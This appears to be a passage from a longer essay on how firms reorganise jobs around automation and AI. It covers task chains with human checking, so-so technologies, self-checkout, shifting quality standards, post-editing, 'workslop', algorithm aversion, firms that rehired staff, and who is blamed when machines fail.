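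Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew apparently entered "33" to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. British Airways pilots had already recovered from an incident involving the same confusion. The airline's head of safety, Captain C. Seaman, learned that its training captains had developed their own informal training to prevent it, although the pilots he met were reluctant to admit that the design might be at fault. He objected to relying on people to adapt to a design flaw.

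The training captains were surely right to teach pilots about a known trap, but this protected only the pilots they taught and left the trap in the aircraft. An adaptation like this can be good practice for the person who makes it but a poor outcome for everyone else who uses the same machine. Reporting the adaptation could resolve this conflict. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier study of heart surgery, suggests that the ways people tailor a system can reveal how they process information and make decisions, which designers could use to build better systems.

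Institutions do not always use that information. *Behind Human Error* cites a study by Cook, Woods and McDonald of every incident in one medical service over six months. When an incident involved awkward computer equipment, official reviewers rarely considered how people and the equipment had worked together. They focused on the individuals involved and their need to find better ways of working around the machine.

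## How firms reorganise jobs around a machine's limits

Hospital staff who set up a monitor so they hardly have to touch it are adapting to a machine someone else chose. The firm that chooses the machine has more options. It can change the machine's surroundings, the order of the steps, the tasks in each job, and who does the work the machine leaves undone.

### Simpler surroundings

People can do many things without being able to state the rules they follow, which makes it hard to program a machine to do them. The economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) discusses two ways around this problem. One is machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from examples of what people do. The other is *environmental control*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises as engineering the environment to make up for the machine's limitations.

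One of Autor's examples, according to IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, is Amazon's Kiva robots. They carry whole shelving units across a flat warehouse floor to workers, who pick out the goods by hand, so the robots never have to recognise or grip a product. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who study business, points out that large industrial robots similarly work in cages that keep people away. Newer "collaborative" robots have programmed safety limits that let them work alongside people, so better machines may need less simplification.

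The invoice clerk's firm could simplify her software's environment by making suppliers type their bills into an online form. The software would no longer have to read faint print, and the clerk would no longer spend 100 minutes a day comparing 200 invoices with the originals. But if the form takes suppliers an extra minute per invoice, they would together spend 200 minutes a day, twice what the firm saves. If their accounting systems can send the data directly, nobody has to retype anything, and both the firm and its suppliers benefit.

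### "So-so" technologies

A machine that works well enough to replace people may still save very little. Suppose a firm processes 100,000 invoices a year, and its clerks cost £2 per invoice. One program could do the work for £1.90 per invoice, including the cost of correcting its mistakes, and another could do it for 40p. The first would save the firm only £10,000 a year, while the second would save £160,000, which the firm could use to cut prices, expand and hire people for other work.

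In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that workers have more to fear from "so-so" technologies, like the £1.90 program, than from "brilliant" ones. Automation reduces the demand for labour in the tasks it takes over, which they call the *displacement effect*, but it can also increase demand for labour elsewhere by making production cheaper. A so-so technology displaces just as much labour but brings little productivity gain to offset the loss. Slides published by Development Asia (2022) describe automation as equally bad when no new tasks for people offset it.

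"So-so" refers to how much a technology raises productivity, not how often it makes mistakes. A faultless program is so-so if it costs almost as much as the clerks, while a very cheap one with frequent errors might not be. Errors can still make a technology so-so, because correcting them uses up the savings. If someone else pays for the errors, a firm can also profit from a technology that does more harm than good. Suppose the £1.90 program saves the firm 10p per invoice but its mistakes cost suppliers 15p. The firm has a reason to install it, even though the firm and its suppliers together lose 5p per invoice.

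*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) provides evidence that displacement matters. It compares 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as age and education, from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These comparisons leave out any productivity gains that raised everyone's wages. They also cover automation in general, so they do not show how much of it was so-so automation.

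In an interview for Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), Acemoglu said earlier technologies had eliminated many jobs but also created new ones. The assembly line, for instance, brought work for machinists, engineers and financiers. He and Restrepo think recent automation has not been good enough to create sufficient new work.

### Why a step that people do better may go to AI

A machine that performs badly at one step of a job can still be worth using for that step if it saves a person from checking the steps around it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of this effect. In the model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps to produce anything, and it can carry out each step in one of three ways:

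- In *manual* execution, a person does the step without AI.
- In *augmented* execution, AI does the step and a person checks the result.
- In *automated* execution, AI does the step and passes the result straight to the next AI step without anyone checking it.

An *AI chain* is a run of adjacent AI steps in which a person checks only the last result. The earlier steps are all automated.

If one AI attempt at a step takes a person t minutes to request and check, and succeeds with probability q, then augmented execution takes t / q minutes on average, because the person repeats the attempt until it succeeds. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does. With three steps, its average cost is

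t / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃)

where t is now the time to request the whole chain and check its final result.

Suppose AI has to read an invoice, match it to the firm's original order and prepare the payment. It succeeds at these steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and a clerk takes two minutes to check each attempt. She could do the matching herself in three minutes and either of the other steps in four. If each step is assigned separately, AI should do the first and last, since each would take 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2, minutes of her time on average. The clerk should do the matching, because leaving it to AI would take 2 / 0.5 = 4 minutes of her time. The total is about 7.4 minutes.

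If AI does all three steps in a chain, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The clerk therefore needs about two and a half attempts on average, which take about 4.9 minutes at two minutes each. The chain takes less time than separate handling even though she is better than the AI at matching, because if she did the matching herself, she would also have to check the first step separately. With these figures, the chain remains faster until the AI's success rate at matching falls to about 33%.

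Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which AI completes a whole chain of steps on only about one attempt in four. The chain still takes only 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 when the steps are handled separately. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which AI does reliably but which takes a person 25 units to do or check. AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, but giving it that step is worthwhile because nobody then has to spend those 25 units.

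### When the final check misses errors

The clerk's saving depends on three favourable assumptions. The first is that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but software that fails to match an unusual invoice once may fail every time. Suppose the AI cannot match half of all invoices, and the clerk tries the chain once, then handles the steps separately if it fails. Her average time is 2 + 0.595 × 7.4, or about 6.4 minutes, so most of the saving disappears.

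Second, checking the final result takes no longer than checking a single step. Demirer and colleagues note that firms could still gain from chains if each extra step added a little checking time. But if the clerk needs three minutes instead of two to check a payment that AI has prepared from start to finish, the chain takes 7.4 minutes, the same as handling the steps separately. She might well need the extra minute, because it is hard to review work she has not done herself.

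The third assumption matters most for quality. In the model, a person repeats the chain until it succeeds, so the final check must recognise every failure. If the check finds only a share d of the failures, the clerk accepts the others as finished. The average time per invoice becomes

t / (1 − (1 − Q) × d)

where Q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, here 0.405. The share of accepted payments that are wrong is

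(1 − Q) × (1 − d) / (1 − (1 − Q) × d)

| Failures the check finds | Minutes per invoice | Accepted payments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9 | 0% |
| 80% | 3.8 | 23% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 42% |
| 0% | 2.0 | 60% |

A clerk who checks less carefully looks more productive, because she doesn't have to send back the mistakes she misses. If a firm measured only minutes per invoice, a clerk who approved everything would appear more than twice as efficient as one who caught every mistake. The firm would in effect have changed the task from paying the right amount to getting a payment approved.

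The same weakness does much less harm under separate handling. If the clerk still finds 80% of failures but does the matching herself without mistakes, about 4% of payments are wrong and each invoice takes 7.3 minutes. By comparison, the chain saves about 3.5 minutes per invoice but adds roughly 18 wrong payments per hundred. It is worthwhile only if a wrong payment creates less than about 19 minutes of work, which seems unlikely once a supplier has to phone and complain.

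### Moving steps and redrawing jobs

Firms can also make chains possible by reordering the work. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Each of the easier steps takes a person 8 units of time, or about 8.6 units (6 / 0.7) with AI. If the easier and harder steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the workflow takes 28 units in total. If the same steps are reordered so that the two easier ones are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check at the end, and the total falls to about 24.

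Rearranging work can be less attractive than this suggests, because some steps have to come in a certain order and a step may have uses outside the chain. *Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design* (Crowston and Bolici, 2020) discusses a computer support specialist who answers users' questions and monitors the systems' performance. Answering questions helps with the monitoring, because a change in the kinds of problems people report can be a sign that something is wrong. If software answers all the questions, the specialist needs another way to detect problems with the systems.

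Over a longer period, the firm can change which tasks belong to which job. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, so it can be wasteful to have an expensive specialist do simple work. But if the job is split, one worker has to spend paid time explaining the work to another. If checking the AI's work requires less skill than doing it, one person can take on more tasks at low cost, but handing work over also costs less, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

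In the model, an automated step requires no skill, and the person at the end needs only the skill to check the last result. If people learn that skill by doing the work, as Bainbridge argued, the firm must still pay for someone to learn it, for example by leaving some of the matching to people.

### Evidence on adjacent steps

If firms use chains, AI should tend to do adjacent steps. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each of more than 850 occupations. They identified the tasks AI was doing from data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order.

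Runs of AI-performed tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business catalogue, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task just before it, and the difference was about the same for the task just after. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared tasks within the same family of occupations, or tasks involving similar activities, but this is still sizeable because AI did only 13% of the O\*NET tasks overall. Whether AI did the task two places away made no clear difference in these stricter comparisons.

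Demirer and colleagues also tested whether AI does less of the work when the tasks it could do are scattered. The business catalogue showed this pattern clearly, but O\*NET did not. They suggest that the effect was easier to detect in the catalogue because it records the order of tasks. However, the catalogue covers a narrower range of work, and they had to take its information about AI use from similar O\*NET tasks.

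These results fit the model, but as Demirer and colleagues say, they are associations and do not show that AI use at one step causes AI use at the next. Someone who already has a chatbot open for one task may try it on the next. The researchers also counted a task as done by AI whether or not a person had checked the result, so the data cannot show that anyone skipped the intermediate checks. The data also do not include how long each step would have taken a person. The claim that firms use AI for steps that people do better therefore rests mainly on the model.

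### Ten thousand redesigned jobs

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, looked at what might fill a job after AI takes over some of its tasks. They took 10,000 roles from job advertisements for the UK Civil Service, choosing those with many tasks AI could do alongside others it couldn't. They then used a language model to remove the tasks it classified as ones AI could perform, replace each with a new one meant to make the role more productive, and propose extra work for any time left over.

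Of the replacement tasks, 66% explicitly involved reviewing, validating or checking AI output. A language model generated these redesigns in a single run for each role. Nobody observed them in a workplace, and no managers or postholders tested whether they would work. The figure therefore shows what a language model tends to suggest when asked to redesign a job. It could still matter if managers start asking language models for the same advice.

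The changes were also smaller than they might seem from the 66%. The language model replaced at least one task in 96% of roles but only 12% of tasks overall, so new reviewing tasks replaced roughly 8% of all original tasks. Administration fell from 30% to 24.6% of working time, while the category that includes checking and quality control rose from 8.7% to 14.5%.

Where the redesign freed any time, it freed an average of about 2.7 hours a week, which the language model mostly filled with routine reports and monitoring rather than work that people do especially well. This extra work scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of a task AI could do, compared with 0.41 for the tasks that stayed in the role. When the researchers told the language model to choose work that AI could not already do well, the score fell only to 0.47. However, the share of extra tasks that involved direct contact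 with people, such as coaching or helping court users, rose from about 23% to 44%. The instructions therefore affected what the redesigned job contained, though the change made little difference to the role as a whole.

In a separate exercise, a language model redesigned 80 teams, each of which had to lose one post. It usually merged overlapping roles, and the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7%, while the number of posts fell by 6.4%. Junior posts fell by 13.6%, while senior posts rose slightly. Ledingham and colleagues warn that cutting junior posts may erode the experience people need to oversee AI. The exercise gives a concrete example of Bainbridge's worry about who will learn the work, but it does not forecast how many posts AI will remove, because the researchers imposed the job losses.

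### Self-checkout and unpaid work

Firms can also shift the work a machine doesn't do to their customers. At a supermarket self-checkout, the customer finds the barcodes, scans the goods and packs them. An employee watches several terminals, checks the ages of people buying alcohol and helps when a machine stops. The shop has automated the payment, but customers now do much of the cashier's work for free.

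Suppose a cashier needs two minutes to scan a basket of shopping while the customer waits. At a self-checkout terminal, the customer takes four minutes to scan it and needs half a minute of an employee's time on average.

| Minutes per basket | Cashier | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 0.5 |
| Customer, excluding the queue | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4.5 |

The shop's staff time falls by 75%, so its productivity appears to have quadrupled, although staff and customers together spend slightly more time on each basket. Shorter queues could reverse this, because a shop can fit several terminals in the space of one or two staffed tills. If the queue shortens by more than two minutes, customers save time as well. If the shop removes so many cashiers that the queues stay as long as before, each customer loses two minutes. Some people may prefer the terminal anyway, while others, such as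 those with poor eyesight, may need much longer than four minutes to use it.

Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, call the work people do to keep automated systems running "the human fix". They discuss self-checkouts and social media moderation, where software and large teams of people both look for harmful posts. They also mention people who steer delivery robots remotely. Customers and workers often get little or no training for this work, and people who see only the finished service may not know anyone does it. Katzenbach and colleagues argue that the human fix is a permanent part of automation, and that hiding it makes machines seem more capable than they are.

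### Hidden failure or productive change

Their account explains how a machine can appear to succeed while people make up for its failures. But two cases, chosen to be different from each other, cannot show that all automation will always need such work. Needing it is also not necessarily a sign of failure. The warehouse robots would be useless without workers to pick out the goods, but by carrying the shelves they may still save those workers a great deal of walking.

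Economists often see reorganisation as the way new technologies become productive. Demirer and colleagues note that steam engines, electricity and computers brought only modest gains at first, and their full gains came after firms had reorganised production around them. Their model produces a similar pattern. In one example with two steps, AI is not worth using until its quality, measured from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. The firm then uses it for the easier step, and further improvements bring smaller and smaller gains. At about 0.92 it becomes worthwhile to have AI do both steps in sequence, and the benefit of each further improvement jumps. In Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Peyman Shahidi, who co-developed the model, says that until firms reach such a threshold, "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains".

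This view also has a weakness, because early results would be disappointing both for a technology that will pay off after reorganisation and for one that never will. Steam, electricity and computers are known successes, so a firm can't use them to judge which kind it has bought. A manager could use the same argument to defend any failing system for years, unless she says beforehand which costs should fall and by when.

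Both views can be right about different parts of the same system, and one can often tell which applies by comparing results of equal quality and counting everyone's time. The three-step chain is a real improvement if the clerk catches every failure, because a correct payment then takes 4.9 minutes instead of 7.4. If she misses a fifth of the failures, some of the time apparently saved will be spent by suppliers when they find the wrong payments. Shops and accounts departments usually record their own staff's hours but not the time customers and suppliers spend, so their figures can show the same gain even when some of the work has shifted to people outside the firm.

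## How the accepted standard of quality falls or holds

Suppliers who keep having to correct a firm's wrong payments may complain, stop supplying the firm, or get used to it. Their response depends partly on their accepted standard, the lowest quality they will let pass, which can change with experience.

### A standard that follows experience

Organisation theorists have a simple rule for how people revise a goal after seeing results:

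new standard = old standard + k × (delivered quality − old standard)

where k is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose a firm's customers expect its helpline to settle 90 out of 100 queries on the first call, and the firm replaces its staff with a chatbot that settles 70. If k is 0.3, the customers' standard falls to 84 after one period, then to 79.8 and 76.9. It keeps getting closer to 70, although nobody has decided that 70 is good enough. The rule also works in the other direction, so a better chatbot would gradually raise the standard.

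Customers may leave before their standard has time to fall. Suppose they leave when quality is more than 15 points below their standard. A sudden drop from 90 to 70 creates a 20-point gap, so they leave at once. But if quality falls by only 3 points per period, their standard falls too. Each period, the decline adds 3 points to the gap and the adjustment removes 30% of it, so the gap never exceeds 3 / 0.3 = 10 points. The customers therefore stay, even after seven periods, when the helpline settles only 69 queries, one fewer than after the sudden drop.

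The rule is a simplified version of a model that Richard Cyert and James March proposed in 1963. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) explain, the original has three reference points: the organisation's past goal, its past performance and the past performance of comparable organisations. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and competing helplines still settle 90 queries, the customers' standard ends up at 78 instead of 70. If the competitors install similar chatbots and also drop to 70, the standard falls to 70 too.

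Most of the evidence for the model comes from targets that managers set for their own organisations. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied groups playing the top managers of simulated companies. A model in which the groups adjusted their targets in response to the gap between results and the old target described their behaviour better than the alternatives she tested, although the groups tended to be optimistic and did not always adjust in small steps. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found that both the previous target and the gap affected the new target in a real firm.

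A more recent test gave the model less support. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, analysed 336 attempts by teams of MBA students to run a simulated battery manufacturer, in which the teams set their own sales targets. When performance was the same, a higher target one year led to a slightly lower target the next, whereas the model predicts a higher one. The weights also added up to 0.78 instead of 1. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the game bankrupted teams that fell well short of their targets, which gave teams with unrealistic targets a reason to aim lower the next year.

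*Rationalizing Organizational Change* objects more broadly that researchers have rarely tested this kind of theory against others, such as rational choice, and so may have counted cases as confirmation when people were doing something else. For example, a customer might stay with the chatbot because she has learned that every other helpline is just as bad. She now expects less, but she would gladly pay a little more to have the old service back. Her expectation has fallen to 70 while her idea of good service is still 90, and someone who saw only that she stayed could not tell whether her standard had fallen too.

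None of these studies measured the quality people will accept from a machine, so the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. The rule shows how a standard could fall without anyone deciding to lower it, but it isn't evidence that this usually happens.

### Telling users what to expect

A firm can also try to change people's expectations before they use a machine. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested this in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* with an assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails and highlights them so that users can click to add the meetings to a calendar. In early trials people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint them.

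In the main experiment, 325 people dealt with 20 emails each, using one of two versions of the assistant. Both were right on ten emails and wrong on ten, but they made different kinds of mistakes:

| | Version with more false alarms | Version with more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Requests it missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails it left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails it highlighted by mistake | 8 | 2 |

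People who used the version with more false alarms rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher. They were also more willing to accept it, averaging 5.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.12 for the version that missed more requests. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believe that users mind visible mistakes more than missed opportunities. They suggest this happened because a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, whereas after a miss the user has to find the request and enter the meeting by hand.

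That explanation is plausible, but the counts in the table imply that people with the first version received seven real meeting requests and people with the second received 13. Having more meetings to arrange may have annoyed the second group, regardless of the kind of mistake. Researchers would have to give both groups the same emails to separate the effect of the mistakes from that of the extra meetings.

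Misses can be worse than false alarms because they are dangerous. For this reason, the researchers in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) expected people to judge a failure to detect someone more harshly than a false alarm. "90% accurate" is therefore an incomplete standard, because it doesn't specify which errors make up the other 10%.

Some participants in the email experiment saw either a gauge showing 50% accuracy, a few example sentences with the assistant's decisions, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections before the task. In a preliminary study, people who saw the gauge expected accuracy to be about 11 points lower than people who did not. In the main experiment, the three techniques raised acceptance only for the version with more misses, from 4.56 to 5.23. They made no significant difference for the other version,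 which had roughly met people's expectations. The increase needs repeating because it comes from 81 people and there was no significant effect across both versions.

The techniques did not help people handle the emails faster or more accurately. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, although moving it apparently did not change which version the researchers had assigned to each participant. Honest warnings can spare users disappointment and help them decide whether to use a machine. But Kocielnik and colleagues also show that people can become more satisfied with a poor machine that has not improved, so a firm should not treat higher satisfaction as proof of higher quality. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a study of AI that translates computer code, cites research in which people were also more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

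### Light and full correction in machine translation

In translation, clients and agencies often openly set a lower standard. In *post-editing*, a translator corrects a machine's first draft. In *light* post-editing, the translator corrects errors of meaning and leaves clumsy phrasing alone. *Full* post-editing should produce a result about as good as a human translation. An international standard, ISO 18587, sets requirements for full post-editing.

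Suppose a manual says to close a valve before starting a pump, and the machine translates this as "Before the starting of the pump it is necessary that the valve is open." A translator doing light post-editing would only change "open" to "closed." One doing full post-editing would write, "Close the valve before starting the pump." Both versions are safe, but the second is easier to read.

The client or the translation agency usually chooses the level of correction, depending on what the text is for. Light correction may be enough for an internal report that a few engineers will read once, but not for an advertisement. The reader generally has no say, and may not know that the text began as a machine translation.

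A translator's pay can affect how thoroughly she corrects machine output. Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. Suppose a translator earns 10p a word and translates 300 words an hour, which makes £30. At 6p a word for post-editing, she has to correct 500 words an hour to earn the same. If the machine's output is so poor that she can fully correct only 400, she earns £24. She can accept the loss, refuse the work, or correct less than the client ordered. If she corrects less, the client has paid for full post-editing but receives something closer to light post-editing.

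Correcting a machine's translation, known as post-editing, does not always lower quality. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) compared it with translating from scratch, from English into Arabic, French and German, and found that post-editing was faster and produced better translations. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) found that post-edited texts used simpler language and stayed closer to the original's wording than translations from scratch. Both can be true, since a text can contain fewer mistakes and still read less naturally. This is a good trade for a pump manual but may not be for a novel. Both studies are older than today's language models, which produce much better first versions and leave the translator with different things to correct.

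### "Workslop"

Colleagues who send each other reports rarely agree on a standard in advance. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, they argue that it moves the burden to the recipient, who has to interpret, correct or redo it.

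In a survey of 1,150 US adults who described themselves as desk workers, about 40% said they had received AI "workslop" in the past month, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). BetterUp, the leadership coaching company that ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, says recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each case. It estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

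Those two costs are inconsistent as stated. At $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees, the total would be about $22 million a year. The total is about $9 million only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop, which averages about $75 a month across all employees.

The time estimates are also uncertain because they come from people's memories of work that had irritated them. Recipients may not know whether a colleague used AI, and people wrote poor memos before chatbots existed, so some of this time would have been lost anyway. Nobody can say how much without comparable answers from before 2022. The survey also covered only work that was bad by definition, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted work is bad or how much time the rest saved.

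BetterUp also presents its own product as the solution to the problem. Its figures may still be right, but this is a reason to want confirmation from researchers without a commercial interest. Later rounds of the survey, up to March 2026, brought the total to nearly 2,300 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. BetterUp reports that 44% of the Canadian desk workers had received workslop, which suggests that the complaint is not confined to one country. The larger sample does not remove the survey's weaknesses, because the questions were the same.

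*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey that is better designed in one respect. A company asked its employees both what value AI tools had given them and how much time they had lost to colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. Their answers at least make it possible to compare what people believe they gain as senders with what they believe they lose as recipients.

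People who receive bad work do not always lower their standards. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports another survey, in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work on to the next person instead of removing it. Recipients looked for signs that the sender had taken care, and lost trust if they found none. One wrote that after repeated incidents they would "be on guard for any future work from that person". Another objected even to an honest label asking colleagues to check AI-generated content, asking why they should take the time to read something the sender had not.

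A bad reputation gives senders a reason to check their work only if it can hurt them. A junior employee can hardly refuse to read her manager's report, and a client who deals with a firm only once won't receive another report to distrust. Expectations about appearance can also rise while substance gets worse. Someone quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how people use AI to manage the impression they make at work, called it dangerous to always try to appear perfect, because others start to expect it.

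### People who give up on a machine

The adaptation rule assumes that people keep using the machine and adjust, but they may instead abandon it after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated this in five forecasting experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some, the task was to predict how well MBA students would do, based on their applications.

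Participants first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. The model was the better forecaster, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

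These participants held the machine to a higher standard than the person, rather than lowering their standard to match its performance, and chose worse forecasts as a result. Algorithm aversion can lead people to reject a good machine, even though it can also prevent a firm from getting away with a bad one.

Similar reactions occur in work where errors are dangerous. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found that when an AI system did not meet people's expectations, they easily became distrustful or frustrated, or stopped using it, especially if they already disliked such systems.

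Whether people adjust to a flawed system or stop using it probably depends on whether they can see its errors and whether they have an alternative. The forecasting participants saw how the model's predictions turned out and could choose a human forecast instead. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants got no feedback on how often the chatbot was wrong. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The slider in the email experiment may have worked because it also gave people some control.

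### Firms that brought people back

If enough customers complain or leave, a firm may have to restore its old standard. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents, a figure nobody outside the company had audited. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told Bloomberg that the attempt to cut costs had gone too far and resulted in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again for disputes, complicated cases and customers who wanted to speak to a human.

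Klarna kept the assistant for routine questions, so it did not return to the old arrangement. One could describe the episode as a failure of automation or as an expensive way for the firm to learn which part of the job to automate.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this at Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when deciding that it no longer needed the jobs.

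Klarna's chief executive said the service had become worse, whereas Commonwealth Bank had misjudged how much work was left for people. Employees who could turn to a union and a tribunal also put pressure on the bank. Without that pressure, it might have kept covering the shortfall with overtime, and customers might have got used to waiting.

Ravindran and colleagues classify cases like Klarna's as "quality-driven reversion", in which a firm withdraws or redesigns automation because quality, reliability or customer experience has fallen below an acceptable threshold. Klarna is their only example. They call their classification a hypothesis for future testing, but they also say the lesson applies directly to Indian call centres and financial firms, a claim that a single case cannot support.

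The threshold in their definition may also move. If the service drops to 70, the firm has to act if the threshold is still 80, but not if customers' standard has meanwhile slipped to 72 and they tolerate a few points less. A slow decline is therefore less likely to be reversed than a sudden one, even if it goes further.

News reports cannot show how common reversals are, because a famous company that rehires people makes a good story, while one that lets its service get slightly worse every year has no reason to announce it. Companies also do not always return to human staff out of concern for quality. Ravindran and colleagues estimate that a call-centre agent in India costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, compared with 4 to 9 for a professionally managed voice AI. But they also cite a forecast by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved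 query, which is more than many offshore agents cost. If that happens, firms may rehire people just because they are cheaper, and customers would have no more influence over that decision than they had over the decision to automate.

### Cheaper products and hidden declines

A client can benefit from accepting lower quality if the price falls by more than the lost quality is worth. Suppose full post-editing of a report costs £100 and light post-editing £60, and the better style is worth £10 to the client. Light post-editing is the better choice, because it saves £40 and loses only £10 worth of style. But if the agency charges £100 for full post-editing and delivers the light version, the client loses the same £10 worth of style and saves nothing.

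To make the first kind of choice, buyers need to know how good a system is, and they can easily overestimate it. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants received advice from AI systems of low, medium or high accuracy. When they did not know the accuracy, they overestimated the two weaker systems. When the researchers disclosed it, people relied less on those two, but about as much as before on the best one. Participants gave their estimates after deciding whether to follow the advice, so some may have been justifying their decisions. The change in reliance is better evidence that hiding the accuracy had benefited the weaker systems.

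The information also has to be in a form that buyers understand. People interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to ordinary users, would accept an imperfect system if its performance was within a range they found acceptable. Almost all of them understood an error rate, but many struggled with a margin of error. The helpline's customers could probably use the fact that the chatbot settles 70 queries in 100, while the staff settled 90.

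Some declines in quality are hard to see because the people who would have noticed them are absent. *The Fabricated Front* describes workers who expect an AI note-taker to record a meeting and so pay less attention or do not attend. The fewer people attend, the fewer can say that the notes are wrong. If the software left out a task assigned to someone who was absent, she would never find out about it, and everyone who read the notes would think they were complete. Complaints about the software could therefore fall as attendance falls.

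Other declines are obvious, but people cannot refuse them. Someone who has to apply for a state benefit through a chatbot cannot apply elsewhere, so her continued use of it is not evidence that she finds it acceptable. A firm or public office could learn more by letting callers choose between a person and the chatbot, with similar waits, and counting how many choose each. Klarna's offer of a human agent could provide this information if the agent is easy to reach. If callers have to get through ten minutes of menus first, few will ask for a person, even if most want one.

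## Who is held responsible when the machine fails

An employee who must sign off a machine's work may have as little choice as someone who can claim a benefit only through a chatbot. Suppose the invoice clerk's manager allows her 20 minutes a day to approve the software's 200 records. Comparing one record with the paper invoice takes half a minute, so she can check 40. The firm pays whatever amounts the software entered for the other 160, but the payment system records her as the approver of all 200, including any unchecked payment that a supplier later complains about.

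The software now has authority over those payments, but she is still responsible for them, and would be even if she didn't feel responsible. Likewise, the air traffic controllers who felt less responsible for the conflicts a tool had taken over might still have had to answer for a collision.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over what it did. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, because the failure appears to be the nearest operator's fault.

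One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

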